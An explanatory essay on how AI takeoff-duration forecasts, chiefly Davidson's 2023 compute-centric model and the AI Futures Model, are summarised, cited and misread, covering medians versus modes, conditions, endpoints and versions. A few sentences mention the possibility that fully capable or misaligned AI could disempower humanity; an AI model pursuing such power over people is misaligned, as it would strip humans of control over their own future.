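# How estimates of AI takeoff duration are reported, cited and misread

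## What a takeoff duration is and which number gets quoted

*Takeoff* is the transition from useful but limited artificial intelligence (AI) to AI that can do all mental work as well as people, or far better. Researchers disagree about whether it would take months, years or decades. Governments and companies care because the answer determines how long they would have to react once AI starts to have very large effects. Several groups have therefore built mathematical models to estimate how long the transition would take, which is called the *takeoff duration*.

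These models rarely produce a single answer. Most of the inputs are uncertain, so modelers run the calculation thousands of times with different inputs and publish the spread of results, which can reach from under a year to more than a decade. Blog posts, news stories and policy papers usually quote one figure from that spread, the *headline figure*. Readers need a few statistical distinctions to judge whether that figure was chosen fairly, and all of them can be illustrated with small numbers.

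### Two levels and a speed

A takeoff model needs a starting level of AI capability, an ending level, and an estimate of how fast AI moves between them. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), calculates the time as roughly distance divided by average speed. It measures distance in *effective compute*, which is the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by a factor for how much better the algorithms have become. If the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

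Suppose that AI at the end level needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as AI at the start level, and that developers increase the effective compute of their largest training runs tenfold every year. That is three tenfold steps, so takeoff lasts three years. Serious models allow the speed to change along the way, because AI that can do part of the research helps to speed up the rest. If each tenfold step takes half as long as the one before, the steps last twelve, six and three months, and takeoff lasts 21 months. The numbers in both examples are invented. Much of the dispute among modelers is about how strong this acceleration would be, and how soon a shortage of chips for experiments, or some task that only people can do, would limit it.

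The formula leaves the start and end levels open, and modelers choose them differently. Davidson measures from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from the switch and could make it within a year if they gave it priority. He calls the 20% "fairly arbitrary", but reasons that AI might pass 5% through a single success such as driving, and might already be transforming the world by 50%. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, measures from the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI developer, to superintelligence. The group defines superintelligence as an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice as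 much as the best humans exceed the median professional. A three-year takeoff in Davidson's model therefore covers a different change in AI capability than a three-year takeoff in the *AI Futures Model*.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the word "takeoff", used a third pair: from human-level AI to superintelligence. It is easy to slip from one pair to another. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, describe Davidson's model as an estimate of "the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems". That is Bostrom's stretch of road. Davidson's main result covers the stretch before it, and his guess for Bostrom's stretch was less than a year, so a reader who attached his median of about three years to RAND's description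 would be at least three times too high. (A paragraph later, Sarma and colleagues summarize the same result with yet another pair, from AI that marginally speeds up research to AI that can fully replace human researchers.)

A level can also describe either what AI can do or what people have done with it. Davidson's end level requires AI that *could* replace all human cognitive labor, with enough chips to run the necessary copies, but it doesn't require that anyone has lost a job. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability, its deployment in widely used products, and the onset of measurable effects on society. They point out that US factories saw broad productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after first adopting it. AI may well spread faster, but a takeoff model that stops at capability doesn't support a claim about employment such as "AI will take every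 office job within three years."

### A duration is not a date

A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach some level. If AI reaches the start level in 2028 and takeoff lasts three years, it reaches the end level in 2031. If the start slips to 2032, the end slips to 2035, but takeoff is just as fast.

Forecasters sometimes revise their arrival dates and takeoff durations in opposite directions. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project compared the results of the group's model, run with his own inputs, with his own forecast after allowing for the model's gaps. He moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, but raised the chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of it from 43% to 60%. Summarizing these adjustments as "slower" would misstate his takeoff forecast.

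Davidson found that if the effective compute required for full automation is held fixed, a slower takeoff makes full automation arrive *sooner*. In this comparison, a slow takeoff means that partly capable systems appear early and spend more years helping with the research. So "slow takeoff" doesn't mean "a long way off", although the phrases sound similar in meaning in ordinary English.

The AI Futures Project wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), a reply to newspaper coverage of its forecasts, that takeoff is at least as important to predict as when a milestone will arrive, but gets far less attention.

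### Three headlines from one curve

In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, modelers run a model many times, each time drawing its inputs at random from their assumed ranges. Suppose five runs give takeoffs of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12 years. The *mode*, or most likely value, is 1 year. The *median*, or middle result, is 2 years. The *mean*, or average, is 4 years, because the 12-year run raises it. With a thousand runs, the modelers could set aside the 100 shortest and the 100 longest and publish the range of the rest. This *80% interval* runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, leaving a one-in-ten chance of a shorter takeoff and a one-in-ten chance of a longer one.

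Takeoff durations behave like the five runs. They can't be less than zero but they can be very long, so the upper tail stretches and the three "middle" values come apart. How far apart? Davidson's simulation has a median of 2.9 years and an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. A lognormal curve, which is a bell curve drawn on the logarithm of the duration, can be fitted to those figures by hand. It has two parameters:

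- μ sets the median, which is e^μ. So μ = ln 2.9 ≈ 1.06.
- σ sets the spread. On the logarithmic scale an 80% interval is 2.56 σ wide, so σ = (ln 12.5 − ln 0.8) / 2.56 ≈ 1.07.

The mode of a lognormal curve is e^(μ − σ²), here about 0.9 years, and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), about 5.2 years.

| Statistic | Value on the illustrative curve | Headline | Chance that takeoff is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
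| Mode | 0.9 years | "Takeoff most likely to last 11 months" | 14% |
| Median | 2.9 years | "Takeoff as likely as not to be over in three years" | 50% |
| Mean | 5.2 years | "Takeoff to last five years on average" | 70% |

All three headlines correctly describe the same curve, but the one based on the mode seems to me the most misleading. A reader who learns that takeoff will "most likely" last 11 months will probably expect it to be over within a year, and on this curve the chance of that is only 16%. The mode also depends on the length of the intervals used. If durations are grouped into whole years, the most likely interval is one to two years, with about 20% of the probability.

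The lognormal curve is an illustration, not Davidson's result. It matches the percentiles he published well in the middle of the range, where the 20th percentile is 1.2 years in both and the 80th is 7.2 years on the curve and 7.6 in his figures. It matches less well in the upper tail, where its 99th percentile is 35 years and his is 28. The mean depends heavily on that tail, so the figure of 5.2 years is less reliable than the median.

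Sometimes there is no finite mean to quote. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified model of AI that improves itself, in which the outcome depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is above 1, the growing workforce of AI researchers more than offsets the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress accelerates until it becomes infinite in the equations. Assuming that *r* is above 1, the median wait until that point is 17.3 months, but the mean is infinite because values of *r* barely above 1 produce extremely long waits. There is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. Li and colleagues offer these figures as a check on their mathematics and say that they are not forecasts, but the figures show why a modeler may have good reason to report a median and no mean.

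The width of the interval matters as much as the choice of middle value. The top of Davidson's 80% interval is more than fifteen times the bottom. "About three years" without the interval suggests a range of roughly two to four years, but that range contains only about a quarter of the probability on the fitted curve.

The result of a *median-parameter run* is often mistaken for the median. In such a run, the modeler sets every input to its own median and runs the model once. This is quick and gives a single date for each event, but the result can differ from the median of the Monte Carlo results. For example, suppose a takeoff has two independent stages, each equally likely to last 1, 2 or 6 years. Each stage has a median of 2 years, so the median-parameter run gives 4 years. But the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, and their median is 7. In Davidson's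 case, the single run gave the longer duration. It gave five years at his best-guess inputs, while the simulation gave about three.

Reporters have mixed up these statistics. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared its old *mode* for an AI milestone with the result of a newer *median-parameter run* and presented the difference as a change of mind. The old mode came from *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in April 2025. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that when the scenario came out, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median was already somewhat later than the scenario's timing, which the team still considered close to the most likely year. These views are consistent, for the reason given in the table.

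### What the "if" does to the number

A *conditional forecast* holds only if some stated condition is met. For example, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if the returns to research effort stayed at the levels that past data suggest, and no other bottlenecks emerged, the pace of AI progress after full automation of AI research would increase tenfold within about 1.5 years. Quoting the tenfold increase without those conditions turns it into an unconditional prediction, which they did not make.

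Conditions can hide in a footnote, and they change the arithmetic. Davidson's median of 2.9 years is conditional on AI being able to automate all cognitive tasks by 2100. Round it to a 50% chance of a takeoff under three years, *given* full automation by 2100. To find the overall chance, multiply by the probability that the condition holds. Suppose that probability is 80%:

0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40

Picture a hundred possible futures. In eighty of them AI reaches full automation by 2100, and in forty of those eighty takeoff lasts less than three years. In the other forty it lasts longer. In the last twenty there is no full automation by 2100. So a headline that gives even odds of a takeoff under three years, with no "if", has turned 40% into 50%. (Strictly, 40% is the chance of a short takeoff that finishes by 2100. Some of the last twenty futures might contain a short takeoff in the next century.)

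The 80% figure is illustrative, but Davidson's own simulated dates give a similar probability of full automation by 2100, somewhere between 80% and 90%, which would make the overall chance 40% to 45%. If a future without full automation by 2100 is counted as one in which takeoff never ends, then at 80% the median on the lognormal curve also rises, from 2.9 years to about 4.1. The correction is larger for Li and colleagues, because the spread of *r* they assumed gives only a 74% chance that *r* exceeds 1. The chance of reaching their end point within 17.3 months is therefore about 37%.

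Reporters are not to blame for every missing condition, because forecasters sometimes fail to state their conditions clearly. In the summer of 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would from then on be conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, for example without a government stepping in to slow it down. The forecasters admitted that they had not been clear about this before. Their supplementary materials had implied that they were allowing for such slowdowns, while some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming that there would be none. Readers summarizing the earlier forecasts could not have known to include this condition.

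### Whose number, and from when

*Model output* is the result of the calculation. An *all-things-considered forecast* is what the forecaster believes after adjusting that result for whatever the model leaves out. In Lifland's figures from December 2025, the model output was a 26% chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, which he raised only slightly, to 30%. But he raised the chance of it taking under three years from 43% to 60%, so a reporter could call such a takeoff less likely than not by quoting the model output, or more likely than not by quoting his forecast. His main reason for the change was that the model ignores the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, all of which would speed up takeoff.

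Lifland and Kokotajlo also use different inputs in the model, so "the AI Futures Project's estimate" may mean either man's estimate, before or after adjustment. The group found that several newspapers had mistaken the default results on its website, which came from Lifland's inputs, for Kokotajlo's view. It has since switched the default to Kokotajlo's inputs.

Forecasts also become outdated quickly. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. An article that accurately quoted his December figure in April would have been more than a year off his current view. This example concerns a timeline rather than a duration, but duration estimates can become outdated in the same way.

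### Six questions

The headline "AI takeoff will last three years" leaves six questions unanswered. They are listed below with the answers for Davidson's figure.

1. Which statistic is it? The median of a Monte Carlo simulation.
2. Between which two levels? At the lower level, AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and at the upper level, all of them.
3. Under what condition? That AI reaches the upper level by 2100.
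4. With what range? An 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years.
5. Whose view is it? The output of Davidson's model with his inputs, before he adjusted for what the model leaves out.
6. Of what date? June 2023.

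## The 2023 estimate of three years from 20% to 100% automation

The best-known estimate of takeoff duration, about three years, comes from a report Tom Davidson published on 27 June 2023 as part of his work for Open Philanthropy. A simple calculation gave eight years, a more careful one gave twelve, and later steps reduced it to five, four and finally three. A reader who rejects one of these steps gets a different number.

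The research group Epoch AI coded the model and ran the simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces the accompanying website, where visitors can enter their own inputs.

### The start and the end

Davidson measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. In the first part of his full report, the *Takeoff speeds report*, he defines a cognitive task as any part of someone's work that their brain does or that they could in principle do remotely. When a plumber listens to a pipe and decides what to take apart, that is cognitive work, but the physical effort of taking it apart is not. Davidson weights each task by its share of what people earned in 2020. If 3% of the world's pay that year went to time spent writing emails, then writing emails counts as 3% of tasks.

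"Readily" means at a profit and within a year of making it a priority. "Automate" requires enough chips as well as skill. An AI system that writes emails as well as a person can perform the task, but AI could automate it only if there were enough chips to run the copies needed to replace everyone who writes emails. This requirement changes the duration by less than a year, because chips for running AI are rarely the bottleneck in the simulations.

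Davidson estimated that AI at the 20% level could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, since world output is about $100 trillion and about half of that pays for labor. He thought the AI of 2023 could readily automate less than 1% of tasks. He believed that by the time AI reached the 100% level, it could very likely disempower humanity permanently.

AI can reach either level without anyone putting it to work. On 23 January 2023 Davidson discussed a draft of the report in the post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He guessed that AI would take about three years to go from 20% to 100% in capability, but about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%. Use would lag behind capability because workers and companies with something to lose would resist, and people would hesitate to hand over important decisions.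 Computers and the internet also took decades to show up in economic growth. This assumes that the AI is *aligned*, meaning that it does what people want. If it isn't, he expected the impact to arrive faster than the capability. The ten-year figure is the relevant one for claims about office jobs.

The starting date could not be observed directly either, because the measures of AI capability in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* are mostly, as he writes, "not straightforwardly measurable, at least not today". He considered using economic growth instead, which statisticians already track, but growth may lag far behind what AI can do. The choice of measure also changes the estimated duration. On the website's *Monte Carlo analysis* page, the median time from 20% to 100% automation is 2.9 years. In the same simulation, annual growth of world output takes a median of 2.4 years to rise from 5%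 to 20%, without any allowance for slow adoption.

### From eight years to twelve to five

| Step | Takeoff | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model | 8 years | Growth in spending, chips and algorithms from human effort alone |
| Full model without help from AI | 12 years | Further delays and bottlenecks |
| Full model at best-guess inputs | 5 years | AI that does part of the research |
| Simulation with impossible inputs removed | about 4 years | A smaller typical gap between the two levels |
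| Complete simulation | about 3 years | The possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work |

Davidson first had to estimate how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, or four orders of magnitude, and he considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. Nobody had measured this gap, so he pieced the estimate together from weak evidence.

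One clue comes from language models. OpenAI used about 300 times as much computing power to train GPT-3 as GPT-2. Judging by how much more GPT-3 could do, Davidson guessed that two jumps of that size might be enough to cross the gap. That would take 90,000 times as much computing power, an increase of about five orders of magnitude.

Comparing human brain sizes gives a smaller estimate of the gap. A 10% bigger brain is associated with about 5 extra IQ points, so a brain ten times as big would correspond to about 120 extra points if the pattern held that far. That seemed to Davidson enough to go from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them. An AI model ten times as big might need 10 to 100 times as much training compute, so the gap would be one or two orders of magnitude.

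He also considered how hard it is to hand a fifth of someone's job to a machine without redesigning the job. AI that could take over that fifth within a year might therefore be nearly good enough to take over the rest, which would make the gap smaller. But AI might instead learn 20% of tasks from examples that take seconds to work through and need months-long examples for the rest. In that case the gap would exceed five orders of magnitude.

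A reviewer of the draft objected strongly to this evidence in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The gap concerns the difference between the easiest and hardest tasks for AI, so the reviewer saw little point in measuring how performance rises within a single domain, such as from weak to strong Go players. AI had already passed the best humans in some domains while barely starting on others. The reviewer also argued that several of the clues set only a minimum for the gap. If one clue implies at least two orders of magnitude and another at least four, the gap should be put at four or more, not at an average of three. This criticism implies a longer takeoff than Davidson estimated, but his final report still combined the clues into a best guess of four orders of magnitude.

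Next he needed a speed. Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three things:

effective compute = efficiency of algorithms × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson assumed that companies and governments will eventually "wake up" to AI's value and invest much more. After that, in his toy model, world spending on AI chips doubles every three years, computing power per dollar doubles about every three years at first, and the efficiency of algorithms doubles every 2.2 years. Effective compute is the product of these three quantities, so their growth rates add. He put the combined rate at about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which multiplies effective compute by about 2.5 each year.

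Developers can also progress faster by using a larger share of the world's AI chips for their biggest training run, until they reach a limit. In Davidson's example, this covers one of the four orders of magnitude. At 0.4 orders of magnitude per year, the other three take roughly eight years. He describes this as how long takeoff would last if people used the new AI systems only for demonstrations.

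The full model adds some factors that lengthen takeoff and others that shorten it. Those that lengthen it include a delay between designing better chips and manufacturing them, and a penalty for crowding, because 100 researchers working for one year achieve less than ten working for ten years. With these and other complications, but without any help from AI, takeoff in the best-guess scenario lasts about twelve years.

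Then AI starts to do some of the research. If it automates half of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and get twice as much done. AI can also do its own half on a much larger scale than people did, and the benefit of this depends on how badly the human half holds up the work. In Davidson's model, automating a share *x* of tasks multiplies the yearly output of research by at least 1/(1 − *x*) and, at his best guess for these bottlenecks, by at most 1/(1 − *x*)³:

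- At 20% automation the boost is between 1.25 and about 2.
- At 50% it is between 2 and 8.
- At 75% it is between 4 and 64.

These are immediate boosts. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which slows later progress, and the full model includes this effect.

In the simulations, help from AI shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, and Davidson found that a toy calculation gives the same factor. Let *u* be the share of tasks that only people can do, and let progress run at speed 1/*u*, so that it doubles when half of the tasks are left. Takeoff starts at *u* = 0.8 and ends at *u* = 0. At a constant speed of 1 it would take 0.8 units of time. At speed 1/*u* it takes

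∫₀^0.8 *u* d*u* = 0.8² / 2 = 0.32

and 0.8 / 0.32 = 2.5. Dividing twelve years by 2.5 gives just under five.

Most of the acceleration comes late, so progress in this model is uneven across a three-year takeoff. In the full simulation's median results, algorithmic efficiency doubles about every 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, and about every ten weeks when it is one year away.

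### Ten thousand runs

Davidson knew that his best guesses could be far off, so Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges between cautious and aggressive values. Related inputs tended to move together. For example, if spending on algorithms grew quickly in a run, spending on chips usually did too.

Some combinations of inputs contradict what people knew in 2023. Suppose that training AI that can do everything takes 10³⁰ operations with 2020 algorithms, and that the gap is eight orders of magnitude. Then 10²² operations would be enough to train AI that can do 20% of the world's cognitive work. Developers had already used more than 100 times that amount in a single training run, and no such AI existed. The simulation therefore redrew the inputs whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. Large gaps fail this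 test more often than small ones, so redrawing lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff to about four years.

The last reduction, from four years to three, reflects the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy. AI has plenty of code to learn from, and AI developers face few obstacles to using AI in their own work. By the time AI could automate 20% of tasks across the economy, it might already be doing 40% of the tasks in AI research. In his January post, Davidson guessed that this would make research about 1.8 times faster, compared with 1.3 times if AI were doing only 20% of the tasks.

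He also estimated how long AI would take to go from 20% to 100% automation of the tasks in software and hardware research. The median is 4.3 years, compared with 2.9 for the economy, although AI reaches both levels sooner in research. The research period is longer because it starts earlier, when AI is not yet helping much. A writer citing the time needed to automate AI research should therefore use 4.3 years, not 2.9.

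The table gives the simulated durations in years, together with the ones Davidson himself believed after adjusting for what the model leaves out.

| Percentile | Model, whole economy | Model, AI research | Davidson's view, whole economy | Davidson's view, AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 | 12 |
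| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 | 25 |

The model's percentiles are conditional on full automation by 2100, which has an 89% chance according to the *Monte Carlo analysis* page.

Subtracting the median dates on the same page doesn't give the median takeoff of 2.9 years. The median year in which AI could automate 20% of the economy is 2038.3, and the median year for 100% is 2043.3, a difference of five years. Both the 2.9 and the five are correct. They differ because the run with the middle starting date is generally not the run with the middle duration, and because the dates, unlike the durations, include the runs in which full automation doesn't happen by 2100.

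The page also gives a 74% "probability of slow takeoff" without defining "slow". It probably uses the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition, which Davidson discusses in the report. Under that definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A three-year takeoff can be slow in this sense, even though most people would call it fast.

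### What Davidson himself believed

In the January post, Davidson gave about a 10% chance to a takeoff of less than three months, 25% to less than one year, 50% to less than three years and 80% to less than ten years. For tasks in AI research, he gave about 10% to less than one year, 30% to less than three and 70% to less than ten. He assumed in all of these estimates that AI able to do every cognitive task would arrive by 2100.

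These are nearly the same beliefs as those in the June table, in another format. The 10th percentile in June is 0.3 years, or about three and a half months. Davidson reached these beliefs by adjusting the model's output by eye in two ways. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly because AI might improve in a sudden jump that crosses even a wide gap. He also made takeoff about 30% longer in general, because developers would need time to gather data, put AI to work on research and move people to new tasks.

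The two changes almost cancel at the median, which moves from 2.9 years to 3, but not in the tails. The top of the model's 80% interval is about 16 times the bottom, while the top of Davidson's own interval is about 67 times the bottom. Anyone who compared only the medians would think he had accepted the model's result unchanged, and would miss how much more uncertainty he added. In January he put the probability of a takeoff longer than five years at about 40%.

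His three-year estimate also assumes no unusually large effort to slow AI down out of concern about catastrophic risks, such as holding back deployment for more than six months. It includes only ordinary testing and gradual release. The report's long summary states this condition just above the table of his beliefs, but the short summary gives the same table without it.

Davidson also called his January probabilities "not robust", meaning that new arguments could easily change them and that he would probably come to see them as unreasonable even given what he knew at the time. He said the 10% chance of a takeoff in under three months was especially shaky.

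### What the model leaves out

The three-year estimate depends heavily on how hard it is to build AI that can do everything. Davidson's median requirement is 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. When he varied the inputs one at a time, this requirement had the largest effect on the length of takeoff, followed by the size of the gap between the requirements for 20% and 100% automation. Because many people considered his requirement too high, he also ran the simulation with a median of about 10³¹. Davidson reports that the median takeoff then falls to 1.7 years, with an 80% interval from 0.5 to 6.1 years, and that the median date of full automation is almost ten years earlier, in late 2033. The three-year estimate therefore doesn't support a slower transition for someone who thinks powerful AI is fairly easy to build, because under that assumption his model gives a median of less than two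 years.

The model has no delay between developing an AI system and using it. Adding one could lengthen or shorten takeoff. If early systems take a long time to reach research laboratories, they help less with developing the next ones, and progress is slower. But if later systems are easier to adopt than early ones, the delays shrink during takeoff, which makes it shorter.

The effect also depends on the endpoints. Slow adoption delays AI that *actually adds* $10 trillion a year to the economy, but not AI that *could* kill everyone. Davidson expected the time from the first to the second to be many years shorter than the model implies, and thought it could plausibly be negative, with the dangerous capability arriving before the economic effect. That duration matters more than the three years for a government that plans to wait for visible economic effects before acting, but the headline figure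 does not reflect it.

Capabilities in the model improve smoothly as developers add compute and better algorithms. Davidson gave about a 6% chance to a substantial jump around the human level, by which he meant more than ten years of progress at earlier rates happening at once.

The model also simplifies the inputs to AI development. It doesn't represent training data separately, though data could be slow or quick to collect. It assumes that people whose tasks AI has taken over move to other tasks immediately. Davidson also assumed how fast investment would grow before and after the "wake-up", rather than modeling why companies would invest. Finally, the framework assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to build fully capable AI with the ideas of 2020. If AI instead needs a new kind of algorithm, the timing of that discovery would determine the length of takeoff, and the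 calculation doesn't account for it.

The reviewer of the draft compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer still considered the report close to the best anyone could do with this method, but suggested testing the model, for example by starting it in 2012 and checking how well it predicted the next ten years. The reviewer thought takeoff could well be much faster and start sooner than in the model, because of some new trick in how people train or prompt AI systems. If progress did follow a model like Davidson's, though, the reviewer thought takeoff could take longer than the three years he estimated.

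The same review asked Davidson to present his conclusions as results of the model under particular inputs. The final report's abstract does this with the words "the model's median prediction is just 3 years". A writer who shortens this to "Davidson predicts three years" happens to give the right median but implies the wrong range.

### Which version of the number

Davidson's materials give more than one value for several main figures, so two people can quote him accurately and still contradict each other.

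| Quantity | Main value in the report | Other value |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile of takeoff | 12.5 years | 11 years, in the report's long summary |
| Median takeoff | 2.9 years | 3.6 years, on the website's description page |
| Median year of full automation | 2043 | 2045, on the website's description page |
| Share of tasks AI could automate at "wake-up" | 6% | 3%, in a footnote |
| Algorithms assumed for the 10³⁶ operations | Those of 2020 | Those of 2022, on the website's results page |

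(The year 2044 appears in the report as well, as the result of a single run with best-guess inputs.)

The durations and dates on the website's results page match the report's tables to the decimal. The 3.6 years and 2045 come from another page of the website, the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. That page gives the same condition about 2100 and the same endpoints, so the two pairs of figures must come from different runs of the simulation, probably with different versions of the model or its inputs. When Epoch AI introduced the website, it said it was still developing the model. The code, in Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, has gone through 692 recorded changes with no numbered releases, so no label ties a published figure to a version.

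One known change could have contributed to the difference. AI systems often do better with longer to "think" about a problem, so developers can make up for a smaller training run by using more compute when they run the AI. The reviewer noted that the draft model had this option switched off and urged Davidson to turn it on. The final report includes it, and Davidson writes that it brings full automation about five years forward at his best-guess inputs. That would move the date from 2045 toward 2043, but by more than the observed two-year difference. The change is therefore only a possible explanation, and it isn't certain that the description page is the older of the two.

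The 3% figure seems to be left over from an earlier draft. It remains in a footnote in Open Philanthropy's original copy of the report, and Davidson also used 3% as an example in January when he wrote about investment taking off. The 11-year figure may be left over too, but nothing in the report confirms this or rules it out.

Another discrepancy is unrelated to differences between versions. Davidson writes that if fully capable AI needs 10³⁶ operations, and developers have already completed a training run of 3 × 10²⁴, the gap must be smaller than 7.5 orders of magnitude. The correct figure is about 11.5. The mistake doesn't affect his estimate, because his next argument lowers the limit to nine orders of magnitude.

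These differences are small next to an interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years, and a median of 3.6 years instead of 2.9 is no reason to change one's mind about takeoff. They are more useful for identifying a writer's source. A writer who gives 3.6 years or 2045 probably took the figure from the website's description page, and one who gives a 10% chance of less than three months was quoting Davidson's own beliefs from January, not the simulation.

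## How the three-year estimate was retold

People began repeating the three-year estimate before the final report was published. In March 2023 Davidson presented a draft at GovAI, an AI policy research organization, which shared a recording titled *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He explained the draft on a podcast that spring, and a widely read blog reviewed it in June, about a week before Open Philanthropy published the final version. Most retellings kept the three years but changed another part of the claim, often what AI is supposed to achieve in that time.

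### From cognitive tasks to human jobs

The blog review begins with a forecast that AI will take about three years to go from doing "20% of all human jobs (weighted by economic value)" to doing all of them. Davidson's levels are shares of cognitive tasks, not jobs. If AI could do a fifth of each office worker's tasks, it could do 20% of the office's work without being able to replace a single employee. At the upper level, AI could do all the cognitive tasks in a plumber's job but still couldn't fit a pipe, so many jobs would still need a person.

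The blogger explained that "can automate" means "is theoretically smart enough to automate", and that actual automation would depend on companies adapting the AI and supplying the machinery. This keeps Davidson's distinction between what AI can do and what people use it for. But it is a weaker requirement than his word "readily", which also requires the switch to be quick and profitable. For example, the blogger's definition would include an AI that costs more to run than the worker it replaces, which Davidson's would exclude.

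The distinction also becomes less clear later in the review. Near the end, the blogger describes AI going from "20% of the economy to 100%" in about three years and imagines a substantial fraction of the workforce being fired. Davidson's guess of about ten years for actual automation doesn't appear. One early commenter took the review as a reason to save money and buy property as soon as possible.

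The review describes the simulation as averaging all the runs to get a "mainline world", and doesn't identify the three years as a median. An average is different from a median, and on the illustrative curve for Davidson's results, the average is about five years. The blogger then asks what the confidence intervals are but never gives one for takeoff. Two charts plot the inputs to computing power and the size of the biggest AI each year, but they follow only the median scenario, so they can't show how widely the durations vary.

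The review adds the condition "Unless we choose to slow down" in a footnote but leaves out the requirement that full automation arrive by 2100.

The blog post is still a better guide to the model than these omissions suggest. The blogger called every input "at best an educated guess" and used the interactive website to look for settings that would stop progress from accelerating. Two did. One made extra researchers almost useless, and the other let the tasks that AI can't do hold up everything else. The blogger also found the arithmetic error in Davidson's upper limit for the gap between 20% and 100% automation. Anyone who read to the end would know that the inputs were uncertain, but not that the model's 80% interval ran from under one year to more than twelve.

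### What Davidson said on the podcast

The podcast was an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Davidson told the host, Luisa Rodriguez, that takeoff was as likely to last less than three years as more, which is exactly what a median of three years means. When Rodriguez described the levels as shares of human tasks, Davidson specified cognitive tasks. He also gave a 20% to 25% chance that takeoff would last less than a year and about a 20% chance that it would last more than ten.

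These probabilities match his own adjusted beliefs, while the model gives between 10% and 20% for each. But he introduced them by explaining how to combine the uncertainty about the gap with the uncertainty about the speed of progress, so listeners could easily have taken them for the model's output.

Rodriguez later summarized the median as "a couple of years". A listener who took that to mean two years would think there was a 50% chance of a takeoff shorter than two years. On the illustrative curve, the chance is about 36%.

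Davidson also gave a quick justification of the estimate that differs from the one in his report. Effective compute in the largest training runs had been growing about tenfold a year, he said, and his best guess for the gap was a factor of 1,000 or 3,000. At that speed, developers would cross it in three or four years:

log₁₀ 1,000 = 3 and log₁₀ 3,000 ≈ 3.5

In the report, growth without AI's help is much slower, and takeoff would last about twelve years if AI didn't speed up research. The podcast and the report therefore reach similar numbers for different reasons. Someone who doubts that AI will speed up research could still accept the podcast's arithmetic and its three-year estimate, but would have to reject most of the report's reduction from twelve years.

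Davidson also corrected the tenfold figure, in a note added to the transcript that people who only listened to the episode would have missed. He wrote that the figure described AI as a whole over the past decade, and that large language models had recently grown more like sixfold per year. At that rate, the same gaps would take 3.9 to 4.5 years to cross.

Davidson defined the 20% starting level slightly differently on the podcast than in his report. There, he said that if the world's drivers earn $2 trillion a year, automating driving automates 2% of tasks, because $2 trillion is 2% of world output. His report measures tasks by their share of total pay, and total pay is about half of output, so driving would count for about 4%. AI would have to take over about twice as much work to reach 20% by the podcast's measure.

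He was clearer about the conditions on his forecasts than most people who repeated them. He said several times that the forecasts assumed no concerted effort to slow AI down, and that he hoped people would make one. He didn't mention the condition about 2100, but he explained that someone could reasonably expect more than ten years if they doubted that more computing power and better algorithms would be enough.

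He also said he now thought the report's assumption about the compute needed for full automation was too high, and that a lower figure would make takeoff faster. If AI matched people at all cognitive tasks in the 2020s or early 2030s, as many AI companies expected, he thought one or two years might be the most likely duration. So the three-year estimate was already somewhat out of step with his views when the final report came out.

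### What the promotional text kept

80,000 Hours advertised the episode with a more dramatic number, telling readers that within 15 years AI would likely improve 1,000-fold in a single year. It called this "a prediction based on real economic models" that Davidson had created.

In the interview, Davidson was describing what would happen once AI could do all the work of the employees at a leading AI company. He called a 1,000-fold improvement in a year a "kind of conservative default", provided there was no coordinated effort to slow down. The promotional text leaves out that condition.

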